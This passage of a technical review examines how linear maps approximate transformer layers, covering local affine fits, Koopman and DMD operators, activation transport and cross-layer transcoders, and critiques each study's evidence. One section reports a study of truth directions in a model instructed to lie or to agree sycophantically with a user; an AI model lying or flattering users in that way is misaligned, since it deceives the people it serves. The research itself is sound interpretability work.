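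Whipp concludes that training, not architecture, determines how linear a block is. The main evidence is the contrast between GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, which have the same width, depth and activation function but very different profiles. This rules out those three properties as the explanation, but the models differ in other ways. Balogh found a similar contrast between the two model families and suspects that two design differences are responsible. Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward block in parallel while GPT-2 runs them in sequence, and the two families encode token positions differently.

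Comparisons within one architecture give better evidence that linearity depends on learning. GPT-2's twelve blocks share one design, but their scores range from 0.22 to 0.996. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the linearity of the states fell during pretraining. When they fine-tuned seven models on four tasks, the linearity of the updates rose every time, by up to 0.38. Training clearly affects linearity, but architecture may affect it too.

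### Local maps and their remainders

If one matrix cannot serve all tokens, different matrices might serve different regions of the space of hidden states. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, used such local maps to split each layer's effect into two parts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a hidden state, the anchor, and find the 64 recorded states from the same layer that are most similar to it.
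2. Fit a map that takes each neighbour's state to that neighbour's own next state. The map may only rescale coordinates, only rotate, or be any linear map up to a certain rank.
3. Apply the map to the anchor. Yoo calls the prediction the tokenwise component, because the map takes a single position as input, and treats the difference between the real next state and the prediction as the remainder.
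4. Put the prediction in place of the real next state, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the output distribution moves, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Yoo applied this to about 17,000 pairs of states per layer from Wikipedia text, in seven small models. Five are transformers (DistilGPT2 and four Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), and two are Mamba models, which use a recurrent mechanism instead of attention. The predicted update pointed in almost the same direction as the real one. The remainder was often more than 60 degrees away from the predicted update.

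Yoo then measured the Spearman rank correlation between the size of the fitting error and the change in the output. This correlation is 1 when both quantities put the cases in the same order. The average over layers was between 0.80 and 0.91 for the Pythia models, 0.61 and 0.87 for the Mamba models, and 0.32 for DistilGPT2. Model size does not explain DistilGPT2's low correlation, since the smallest Pythia model had the highest. Yoo interprets the results to mean that most of a layer's effect is a simple change to each token separately, and that the remainder contains a disproportionate share of the computation that matters for the output.

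The method does not separate the two parts as cleanly as this suggests. These correlations come from maps with a maximum rank of 64, but a least-squares map from 64 examples cannot have a higher rank anyway, so the limit has no effect. All seven models have far more than 64 dimensions, so such a map can normally fit all 64 neighbours exactly. When it does, it predicts the anchor's next state by finding the weighted sum of the neighbours' states that is closest to the anchor and applying the same weights to their next states. For an anchor halfway between two neighbours, the prediction is halfway between their next states.

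The neighbours' next states include whatever attention added in their own texts. If the anchor is "bank" in a passage about a river, its nearest neighbours probably also come from passages about rivers, where attention probably added similar information. The local map can reproduce that information without input from any other position, so a small remainder is not evidence that the layer treats each token separately. Yoo accepts that the remainder depends on the chosen class of maps and does not isolate one mechanism.

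The angles are also weak evidence. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is nearly always within three degrees of perpendicular to any given vector, so an error with no structure would make a larger angle with the predicted update than many of Yoo's remainders do.

The correlation between error and output change could also arise simply because larger errors disturb the output more, whatever they contain. This is plausible because Salfati found that small amounts of noise had roughly the same effect on GPT-2's predictions in all 768 directions, averaged over tokens. Showing that the content of the remainder matters would require comparing it with random errors of the same size, and Yoo reports no such comparison.

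Yoo's comparison with small neural networks offers some evidence on this point. It divides the cases by the size of the error relative to the length of the real next state.

| Cases | Error: linear / network | Divergence: linear / network | Rank correlation: linear / network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low error | 0.18 / 0.26 | 0.0006 / 0.0013 | 0.80 / 0.62 |
| Medium error | 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.0027 / 0.0019 | 0.59 / 0.56 |
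| High error | 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.0075 / 0.0025 | 0.06 / 0.53 |
| All | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.0036 / 0.0019 | 0.82 / 0.73 |

Over all cases, the networks made slightly larger errors than the linear maps but disturbed the output only about half as much. Error size therefore cannot fully explain the disturbance, and linear maps do seem to miss something that matters for the model's output. But in the high-error cases, where Yoo's interpretation would place the most important computation, the size of the linear map's error is almost unrelated to how much it disturbs the output (0.06). The overall figure of 0.82 must be due in large part to differences between the three groups.

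The errors are also large in absolute terms, averaging 41% of the next state's length. Yoo does not include the identity baseline among the maps, though it would do better wherever the layer update is shorter than this error.

### Maps fitted on one kind of text

A layer can be nearly linear on each of two kinds of text, but the best matrix can still differ between them. For example, two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of a number x. The best linear map multiplies x by 1 on texts where x is always positive, and by −1 on texts where x is always negative. Each map fits its own kind of text perfectly but gives the wrong sign on every token of the other.

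Whipp repeated the measurements on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, fitting new maps for each text. The profile of scores over the blocks hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.95 with the Wikipedia results. This shows that a block has a similar degree of linearity on all three texts, but not whether any one map would work on all of them.

In a more direct test, Balogh replaced the feed-forward blocks in layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium with four affine maps fitted on Wikipedia text. Before any fine-tuning, perplexity rose by 17.9% on other Wikipedia text and by 36.7% on LAMBADA, a collection of passages from fiction. The increase was about twice as large on the kind of text the maps were not fitted on, but some of the difference could arise because predictions on LAMBADA are more fragile in general. Fitting a set of maps on fiction would test this.

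Balogh also tried to list the tokens for which linear maps fail. On one set of Wikipedia articles, 221 tokens had a clearly higher loss with the linear map in layer 12. Of the 149 that appeared often enough in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still had a clearly higher loss, and 40 had a lower loss with the linear map than with the original block. The correlation between a token's change in loss on the two sets was 0.04. A token's identity is therefore almost useless for predicting where a linear map will fail, even within one kind of text. A classifier given only what the context had added to the hidden state did about as well as one given the whole state, though neither was accurate.

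Rob Manson, writing as nambor, released *refpred-operators* (2026), a set of affine maps for every layer of Gemma-3-1b and Llama-3.2-1B, with a warning about this problem. The maps were fitted on about 1,400 educational web documents using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries. They are meant to describe what each layer usually does, so that a user can subtract the prediction and study the rest. The release includes separate maps for the base models, the instruction-tuned models and chat-formatted text. According to its model card, a map fitted on one domain can be "worse than useless" on another, and maps for prose and arithmetic differ by about 58% where their inputs overlap. The card does not describe the experiment behind this figure, so the figure is weaker evidence than Balogh's perplexities, but it supports the same conclusion and concerns whole layers.

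*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* finds that, in most of the Pythia models it examines, the updates point less along the residual stream when a question requires more steps of relational reasoning. Lengthening the state therefore predicts less of the update on harder questions, so a map that relies on this alignment in ordinary prose would do worse on them.

A map can fail even on the text it was fitted on if the model around it changes. Salfati replaced five layers with linear maps one after another. Explained variance fell from 0.94 to 0.60 across the replacements, and perplexity rose by 151. Each replacement added error and changed the states that reached the next layer, so later maps received inputs unlike those in the intact model.

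## One operator for the whole depth of the network

Using a separate matrix for every layer makes the description of a network long, even if each matrix fits well. A single matrix for all layers would make the description much shorter, and multiplying a direction by it repeatedly would show what happens to that direction over the whole depth of the network. Researchers borrow this idea from dynamical systems, where a fixed rule maps a system's state at one moment to its state at the next, and they treat depth as time.

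The usual justification is Euler's method for differential equations, which approximates a solution of dh/dt = f(h) by taking many short steps of the form h(t + s) = h(t) + s·f(h(t)). *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) notes that the residual update has this form with s = 1. But Euler's method applies the same f at every step, or one that changes smoothly, whereas each transformer layer has its own weights. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, most coordinates of the residual stream are highly correlated from one layer to the next, but the dynamics change with depth.

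### Koopman operators and their eigenvalues

Let F be the rule that takes a state x to the next state. The Koopman operator K acts on functions of the state instead of on the state itself. For a function g that assigns a number to every state, it gives a new function:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

If g measures the length of a hidden state, Kg gives the state's length one layer later. K is linear even if F is not, because evaluating a sum of two functions one layer later gives the same result as evaluating each function there and adding the results: K(ag + bk) = a·Kg + b·Kk for any functions g and k and numbers a and b.

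The drawback is that the space of all functions has infinitely many dimensions, but sometimes a short list of functions is enough. The rule F(x, y) = (2x, y + x²) is not linear, but the next values of x, y and x² are 2x, y + x² and 4x², which are all weighted sums of the same three functions. A list with this property is said to close. A 3 × 3 matrix therefore describes the rule exactly, and takes (3, 1, 9) to (6, 10, 36). Whether a list closes depends on which functions are chosen. For the rule that squares a positive number x, the list x, x², x⁴ and so on never closes, however many powers are added, but log x is enough by itself because each step doubles it. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) acknowledges that practical lists for transformer layers close only approximately.

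Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates such an operator from data. In its basic form, it uses the coordinates of the state as the functions. Given pairs of a state x_i and its successor y_i, it finds the matrix A that minimises Σ‖y_i − Ax_i‖², often with a limit on its rank. This is ordinary least squares, but the pairs can come from many layers at once. The method then splits A into modes, which are directions v that A only rescales:

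Av = λv

λ is the eigenvalue of the mode. After n steps, the component along v is multiplied by λⁿ. Over ten layers, a component with eigenvalue 1.1 grows to about 2.6 times its original size, and one with eigenvalue 0.5 shrinks to about a thousandth. Complex eigenvalues describe rotation. A quarter turn in two dimensions has eigenvalues i and −i, whose fourth powers are 1, so four quarter turns return every vector to its start.

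*DMDIntel* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) applies DMD from token to token within one layer, rather than along depth, to rank the words that influence a classification. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies DMD along depth in image models. It first rescales every state to length 1, which removes overall growth from the eigenvalues.

Powers of an eigenvalue make most sense when the same rule repeats, as in a recurrent network, which applies the same weights to each word in turn. *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models* (Naiman and Azencot, 2021) trained such a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and fitted one matrix to its hidden states. Four eigenvalues had a size above 0.99. A component whose eigenvalue has size 0.994 takes about 800 words to shrink to a hundredth of its original size, so these modes can carry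 information across almost any review. The hidden state's projection onto these modes grew at words such as "mess" and "muddled".

Transformer layers do not repeat in this way. Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, therefore fit a separate operator to each layer and interpret its eigenvalues as stretching at that layer only. They also warn that eigenvalues can mislead when the modes are far from perpendicular. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.4) has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.4, so applying it repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector, but the first application takes (0, 1) to (4, 0.4), which is about four times as long. They aim to predict rather than explain. The share of eigenvalues with a size near 1, measured before training, almost perfectly distinguished training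 runs that later diverged from those that stayed stable (0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### One operator per exam subject

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, by Subhradeep Kayal and Ali Dashti, fits one operator across all the layers of a trained language model. They studied four Qwen2.5 models and three Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The texts were questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. For each subject, they fitted one operator of rank 100 using 100 questions. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, they fitted each operator to 3,600 pairs of neighbouring states. They measured the relative error at each step, always predicting from the true previous state, so errors do not accumulate.

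The average error in Qwen2.5-3B was 0.184 over all subjects. On five randomly chosen subjects it was 0.190, compared with 0.245 for the identity baseline. The fit varied greatly with depth:

| Step | One minus squared error |
|---|---|
| Initial vector to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

The other models had a similar profile, and the median step scored between 0.987 and 0.998. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the network is nearly linear in its interior and strongly nonlinear at both ends.

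Much of this accuracy comes from how little the representations change from one layer to the next. The operator's average error is 78% of the error of the identity baseline, which predicts no change. Kayal and Dashti call the scores in the table variance explained, but their formula does not subtract the mean, so the baseline would also score about 0.99 wherever the layer updates are small enough. They report the baseline only as an average over depth, and the first three steps and the last one contribute roughly half of the operator's total error. The averages therefore do not show whether the operator beats the baseline in the interior, where Kayal and Dashti claim near-linearity.

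The low scores at the ends are also ambiguous. One matrix has to fit all 36 steps, and 30 of them change the state only slightly, so the best compromise will be close to the identity map on most of the data. A first layer that was perfectly linear but very different from the others would still score badly. Showing that the first layer is nonlinear would require fitting it separately.

Dhor and Chen tested a single operator on held-out data, whereas Kayal and Dashti do not mention held-out questions. Dhor and Chen described each state x with a list of functions g(x), some of them nonlinear, and treated the attention output u as an outside input, so that the next values of the functions are approximately A·g(x) + B·u. They compared one operator for all layers with a separate operator for each layer.

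| Model | Error, one operator | Error, separate operators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.433 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.417 | 0.326 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.291 | 0.244 |

These errors can't be compared with Kayal and Dashti's, because they are measured on the functions, not the raw states. But the single operator did worse in all three models, and the eigenvalues of neighbouring layers differed by a median of 3 to 12 times the sampling noise. Dhor and Chen conclude that the eigenvalues of a pooled operator are an artefact of the pooling.

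A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose odd layers double a number and even layers halve it, so that 1 becomes 2 and then 1 again. The single multiplier that best fits both steps by least squares is 0.8. Applying it ten times shrinks the number to about a tenth, but the ten layers actually return it to 1.

Separate operators also have problems. When Dhor and Chen removed the part of the attention output that the state already predicts, the eigenvalues moved by 5 to 9 times the sampling noise, so they depend on a modelling choice that the data do not settle. The modes also give poor control over the model's behaviour. Dhor and Chen tested GPT-2 small on sentences where it has to name the recipient of an object, and measured the margin between the scores of the right and wrong names. Removing eight modes at layer 9 cut this margin by 25%, while removing the eight directions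 of greatest variance cut it by 60%. Removing random directions never cut it by more than 7%, so the modes do contain something relevant. But the 16 modes that mattered most for the task changed considerably between data samples, with a median agreement of only 0.29 between the subspaces they span.

More encouragingly, when they added the logarithm of the state's length to the list of functions, the largest eigenvalue was close to the measured growth in length per layer. The eigenvalue was 1.137 and the growth 1.111 in GPT-2 small, 1.107 and 1.077 in Gemma-2-2B, and 1.291 and 1.326 in Qwen3-8B-Base. The reason for the agreement is unclear, because growth by a constant factor adds a constant to the logarithm, which by itself would give an eigenvalue of 1 and not the growth factor.

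### The nonlinear comparison

Kayal and Dashti argue that a linear operator is sufficient because a nonlinear version, kernel DMD, did worse. Kernel DMD describes a state by its similarity to each recorded state, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), where the width σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They tried five widths, from 0.1 to 2 times a standard choice based on the median distance, with and without whitening, which rescales the data so that all directions vary equally. The errors ranged from 0.64 to 11.83, compared with 0.190 for the linear operator.

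All ten settings did worse than predicting no change, and six did worse than predicting the zero vector, which has an error of 1. Without whitening, the error was lowest at the narrowest width tested, so an even narrower one might have done better. The rise in error at large widths is also suspicious, because a very wide kernel is nearly linear over the range of the data. With suitable regularisation (a penalty that keeps the fit stable), its error should approach that of the linear operator. Kayal and Dashti do not report varying the regularisation. The comparison shows that this implementation failed, but not whether a well-tuned nonlinear method would help.

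### Do fingerprints describe processing?

The paper uses the operators mainly to compare subjects. Kayal and Dashti rank each operator's modes by how much they contribute to the recorded states. They call the subspace spanned by the top 50 modes the subject's spectral fingerprint. They measure the distance between two fingerprints by the angles between the subspaces. Two planes in ordinary space, for example, share a line, so one angle is zero and the other is the angle at which the planes meet.

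MMLU groups its subjects into four categories. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same category 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. Across the seven models, the rate ranged from 63% to 74%. The fingerprints are also reproducible. When Kayal and Dashti split each subject's questions in two and fitted each half separately, the nearest fingerprint from the other half belonged to the same subject 97% of the time. Some neighbours crossed categories. Econometrics, computer security and college computer science all had machine learning among their three nearest neighbours, which they tentatively attribute to a shared quantitative computation.

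But two subjects can have different fingerprints even if the model processes them identically. Suppose every layer doubles every vector, history questions produce states along the first axis, and physics questions produce states along the second. DMD then finds the first axis as the mode for history and the second as the mode for physics. These fingerprints are perpendicular only because the two subjects occupy different parts of the space.

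The paper's results make this explanation plausible. Neighbour purity was 0.72 with all 100 modes, the same as with 50. With all 100, the fingerprint is the space of the operator's possible outputs, and the division into modes and eigenvalues does not affect it. If most layers change the state only slightly, this is nearly the space in which the subject's hidden states vary most. Principal component analysis would find that space without any information about which state follows which.

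Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare fingerprints with such static descriptions, which might show the same alignment with categories. A more direct test of processing would apply the physics operator to history questions, using only states that both the physics and history operators can represent. If the physics operator predicted these states nearly as well as the history operator did, the fingerprints would differ because of the states themselves rather than how the model processes them. Without such tests, the fingerprints are good evidence that subjects have recognisable hidden states, but weak evidence that the model processes them differently.

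### Operators from prompts to responses

Koopman's construction also works for a whole model L that takes a prompt x to a response L(x). Prompts and responses may need different descriptions, so Chowdhury, Chen and Edelman (2026), in *Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations*, use the more general composition operator:

(Cf)(x) = f(L(x))

Here f is a function of responses, such as the number of words, and Cf is a function of prompts. In this example, Cf gives the number of words in the model's response to each prompt.

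A natural definition of the squared length of f is the average of f² over responses, weighted by how often each response occurs. With this definition, C preserves the length of every function if the model is deterministic. Suppose three of four equally likely prompts lead to response A and one to response B, with f(A) = 1 and f(B) = 3. The weighted average of f² over responses is ¾·1 + ¼·9 = 3, and the average of (Cf)² over the four prompts is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3. Length would be preserved even for a model that gave every prompt the same response, so we can't learn anything about a particular model from it.

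Information about the model comes from a finite section, a matrix that predicts a limited set of response features from a limited set of prompt features. It loses the part of the response features that no weighted sum of the prompt features can predict. If the features in each set are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors, lie between 0 and 1. At a singular value of 0.6, the section keeps 36% of the squared length of a response feature and loses the rest.

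Chowdhury and colleagues computed sections for three tasks, with 220 prompts each. The responses came from people and from four language models with 0.36 to 1.1 billion parameters. A separate embedding model turned each text into a vector, which they reduced to 25 features. The mean singular value was 0.787 for summarisation, 0.706 for brainstorming and 0.680 for creative writing, compared with 0.303 when they paired prompts and responses at random. They interpret the differences between tasks as showing that the value falls as tasks become more open-ended.

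Summarisation differs from the other two tasks, but a summary repeats much of its prompt, so its embedding should be easy to predict. The gap between the other two tasks is smaller than the variation between responders, and in a similar analysis with a different embedding model their values were nearly equal (0.707 and 0.706). Human responses also gave singular values similar to the models'. The method therefore seems to measure how much a task constrains its answers. It doesn't use the hidden states, so it can't show how a transformer computes those answers.

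### Concept directions that turn with depth

A single operator for all texts has a testable consequence. Let d be the difference between the average hidden state for true statements and the average for false ones. An affine map that takes every h to Ah + b takes d to Ad, because b cancels. If d is the same under two different instructions at one layer, it must also be the same under both at the next layer, even if each layer has its own A and b.

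*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) computed d at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. The two directions started out nearly parallel, but their cosine similarity began to fall at about layer 9, passed through zero and approached −1. Small initial differences could grow under a shared linear map, but a more natural explanation is that the layers process the states differently depending on the instruction.

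Yang and colleagues summarise the change as the largest drop in similarity from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half, which can be as large as 2. They also shuffled the labels "true" and "false" 10,000 times to see how often meaningless directions would produce an equally large drop. Besides lying, they tested sycophancy, where the model has to agree with a user's false opinion, and a spatial task, where it has to say whether an object is to the left or right from another person's point of view. They used hallucination as a negative control, because a model that lacks the right answer has no known fact to reverse.

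| Task | Average drop | p-value from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Hallucination | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The results for lying and spatial reasoning are strong. For sycophancy, shuffled labels produced at least as large a drop 63% of the time, so the test does not support the paper's claim that the truth direction also rotates for that task. Hallucination, the negative control, passed the test. Yang and colleagues argue that cosine similarity is less informative for this task because true and false statements are not well separated along a single direction. Even so, the measure does not cleanly distinguish the tasks that should show rotation from the control.

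The word "rotation" describes the angle between two averages and need not describe the operation that a layer performs. Suppose that the truth of a statement has the direction (1, 0), that the answer the model is about to give has the direction (0, 1), and that later layers add more and more of the answer. With a growing strength s, the difference between true and false statements is (1, s) under the honest instruction and (1, −s) under the instruction to lie. The cosine similarity is

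(1 − s²) / (1 + s²)

which falls smoothly from 1 at s = 0 to 0 at s = 1 and −0.8 at s = 3. Nothing has rotated, since each layer only added a vector. The main analysis keeps only the trials in which the model obeyed, so the answers under the two instructions are opposite by design. The drop was smaller when the model failed to lie (1.030, against 1.448 when it succeeded), which fits this account, although only six prompts contributed to the lower figure.

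Yang and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model responsible by replacing the outputs of attention heads in the honest run with their average outputs from the lying run. A handful of heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, produced most of the effect on the answer, and similarity fell further as that effect grew. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on the answer or the similarity. Yang and colleagues claim only that the rotation and the lie seem to have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lie. If that cause is in the attention heads, an operator that takes only the current position as input may miss it.

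## Features carried from layer to layer and features built anew

A hidden state contains many features, and a layer can leave one unchanged, move another to a new direction and compute a third from scratch. A score for the whole state averages over these cases, so some researchers examine single features instead. For example, they might ask whether a feature that a sparse autoencoder finds at layer 10 is a linear copy of something at layer 6 or whether the layers in between computed it.

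### Activation Transport Operators

Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, test this in four steps:

1. Record the hidden states at layers l and l + k, at the same token position, for many tokens.
2. Fit an affine map Th + b from the first state to the second by ridge regression. To limit its rank to r, keep only the r strongest singular directions of T.
3. Take a feature's direction d from a sparse autoencoder trained at layer l + k.
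4. Compare the inner product of d with the real state to the inner product of d with the predicted state, on held-out tokens where the feature is active.

A feature counts as transported if the explained variance is close to 1. If it is low, the feature is taken to be synthesised by later layers. The experiments used 250,000 tokens of text and Gemma 2 2B, whose hidden states each have 2,304 numbers. About 5% of each autoencoder's 16,384 features were kept, with preference given to those with a coherent meaning and a clear causal effect.

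Many features scored above 0.95 for jumps of one and four layers to layer 10. Scores fell as the jump grew and were generally lower in later layers. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers have room to add features without displacing old ones, while later layers overwrite existing features.

The pattern did not hold for very long jumps. For features at layer 21, the average score was lowest for a jump of ten layers and rose again as the starting layer moved closer to the input. Szablewski and Masiak do not explain this. One possible reason is that the earliest states mostly identify the current token, so an affine map can approximate a feature's average strength for each common token. Comparing the map with a plain table of these averages would test this.

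High scores are weaker evidence of transport than they seem. Because feature directions overlap, the inner product with d also includes contributions from other features, so a map that carried only those other features could still score well. Szablewski and Masiak also don't report an identity baseline, which might score well for a jump of one layer.

They acknowledge three further limits. They tested only one model. Their maps use only the same token position, so a feature that attention copied from another token can fail the test even if the copying was linear. And a new feature that is a weighted sum of old ones counts as transported, so they underestimate how many features are new.

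### The ceiling and the effective dimension

Canonical correlation analysis shows how well any linear map could do. It finds the weighted sum of coordinates at layer l and the weighted sum at layer l + k that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Call these correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. If the later states are rescaled so that all d directions vary equally and independently, the highest explained variance for a map of rank r is

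ceiling(r) = (ρ₁² + … + ρᵣ²) / d

Transport efficiency is the fitted map's explained variance in these rescaled coordinates divided by the ceiling. Szablewski and Masiak also estimate how many dimensions take part in linear transport:

effective dimension = (sum of all ρ²)² / (sum of all ρ⁴)

Suppose the states have four dimensions and the values of ρ² are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to 2, so the ceiling is 0.5 at full rank and 0.375 at rank two. Their squares add up to 1.3, so the effective dimension is 4/1.3, or about 3.1.

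For jumps to layer 10, the effective dimension was 2,198 across one layer, 1,453 across seven and 1,291 across ten. The effective dimension measures how evenly predictability is spread over the directions, not how much of it there is. Halving all four values in the example halves the ceiling but leaves the effective dimension at 3.1. The drop from 2,198 to 1,291 therefore indicates that predictability is concentrated in fewer directions over longer distances. Szablewski and Masiak interpret these figures as the size of the subspace that the layers transport linearly, but a value of 1,291 does not mean that 1,291 directions are preserved.

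The replacement test has a similar problem of scale. Szablewski and Masiak replaced the real states with the map's predictions and measured the damage as a percentage of a maximum, the damage from setting the states to zero. For a jump of ten layers, the damage was 7.1% with five of 256 positions replaced and at most 13.5% with all of them replaced. They call the increase in perplexity marginal.

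However, the maximum they give is 12.4529, which is the natural logarithm of 256,000, the size of Gemma 2's vocabulary. It is therefore the log-perplexity of a model that assigns equal probability to every token. If the intact model had a log-perplexity of 2.5, going 13.5% of the way to 12.45 would raise its perplexity from about 12 to about 47. For jumps of fewer than five layers, the damage in the five-position test stayed below 1.2% of the maximum, which is much better evidence for linear transport over short distances.

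### What happens to an injected vector

Activation Transport Operators learn from correlations in ordinary text, but adding a known vector at one layer and measuring its effect at a later layer gives causal evidence. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) did this in a version of Gemma 2 9B they had fine-tuned to report injected concepts. Their vector for a concept such as "anger" was the hidden state for "Tell me about anger" minus the average state for 152 neutral words. They added it at layer 28 of 42 and recorded how much the state at layer 41 changed.

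They fitted three rules to 140 concepts and tested them on 28 others. An affine map of the injected vector predicted the direction of the later change with an average cosine similarity of 0.85. Rescaling the injected vector gave 0.44, and predicting the same vector for every concept gave 0.31.

The last figure is hard to reconcile with another of their results. The best fixed vector is the average change over the training concepts, yet the changes for 18 held-out concepts had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with that average at layer 41. The two tests may have used different prompts or injection strengths. If 0.75 is the fairer baseline, the affine map adds much less than the comparison with 0.31 suggests. With only 140 examples in thousands of dimensions, many matrices fit the training data perfectly, so the entries of the fitted matrix have little meaning.

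The causal test is more convincing. Fonseca Rivera and Africa added the map's prediction at layer 41, skipping the layers in between. The model then reported an injection with probability 0.503, compared with 0.502 after a real injection at layer 28. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, and random noise of the same length gave 0.309. They did not test adding the average change, which might be enough to trigger a report, since the model can report an injection without identifying the concept.

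The original model had a similar affine map, with a cosine similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the fine-tuned model in the same comparison. But adding that map's predictions to the fine-tuned model did not trigger reports. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that fine-tuning redirected an existing linear pathway. Detection faded gradually as they froze attention in more layers and disappeared only when they froze it in all layers from 29 to 41, so the pathway is not a simple copy along the residual stream.

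### Finding the update that built a feature

A low transport score suggests that a feature is new but does not show what produced it. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of new features in Pythia-160M. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on the state after layer 7, the output of layer 8's feed-forward block, and the state after layer 8. They then searched for triples in which an old feature and an update feature together predict a target feature better than their separate effects would suggest. To test a triple, they removed the update feature and measured the change in the target.

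Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 had a strong effect, meaning a change of at least two standard deviations. In 88% of these strong triples, neither the old feature nor the update feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target, so the usual shortcut of matching features with similar directions would miss them at that threshold. In Gemma 3 4B, where only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples were tested, the share was 53.6%.

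These percentages depend heavily on the cosine similarity threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the Pythia figure falls to 62.1%. An update feature with a cosine similarity of 0.5 still adds half its strength along the target's direction, so many of the "missed" triples may be ordinary direct writing. Two standard deviations may also be a small change for a sparse feature. A feature that has strength 10 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere has a standard deviation of about 1, so losing a fifth of its strength would count as a strong effect.

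The main experiment removed update features only where the old feature was active, so it shows that the update matters, but not that its effect depends on the old feature. In a smaller experiment that partly addresses this limitation, removing the old feature strongly changed the update feature in 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs.

### Transcoders

A transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block. Its decoder sums one output vector per active feature. Training minimises the squared error of the prediction and keeps the features sparse, either with a penalty or by allowing only a fixed number to be active.

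Each feature now reads along one direction and writes along another, which gives a simple weight between features in different layers. If an earlier feature has strength a and writes along d, and a later feature reads along e, the direct contribution to the later feature's input is

a × (d · e)

apart from normalisation. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out, the first factor depends on the text and the second does not. For example, if d is (0.6, 0.8) and e is (1, 0.5), the fixed weight is 1. An earlier feature of strength 3 then adds 3 to the later feature's input.

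The same idea can cover a whole layer. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) keeps the K largest feature scores at one layer and decodes them into the entire next hidden state. Those few features must therefore reconstruct both what the layer carried forward and what it added. The autoencoders of Poduval and colleagues avoid this problem by modelling only what an affine map from the earlier layer does not predict.

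### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and separate transcoders then represent it many times. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder instead. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and of every later one. The predicted output of block l is

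ŷ(l) = W(1→l)·a(1) + … + W(l→l)·a(l)

where a(m) lists the strengths of the features that read at layer m. Training minimises the squared errors of all the blocks plus a sparsity penalty. The largest versions had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had normalised reconstruction errors of 11.5% and 21.7%, with an average of 88 and 235 active features per token.

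When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward blocks of the 18-layer model, the top token matched the original model's on about 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so ordinary text would probably give a higher figure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for transcoders in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on prompts from its own memory tasks. The prompts are too different to compare the two results directly.

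Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement exact for a single prompt. They hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt, and add the difference between each block's real and predicted output as a fixed vector, called an error node. Each feature's input is then the sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and the initial vectors. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" contribute to features that promote the words' first letters, and those features promote the answer "DAG".

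An edge's weight covers all the linear routes between two features, including those through attention heads, so it applies only to the prompt the graph was built from. The graph also doesn't show why attention moved information from one position to another. In a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt", the graph for the next token shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came before it.

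Weights that apply to all prompts exist too, but many of the large ones connect features that are rarely active together. Ameisen and colleagues made the weights easier to interpret by accounting for how often features are active together. For addition, they found features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" that feed a feature for numbers ending in 5. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe open versions of these tools for several small models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

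### What the error nodes hide

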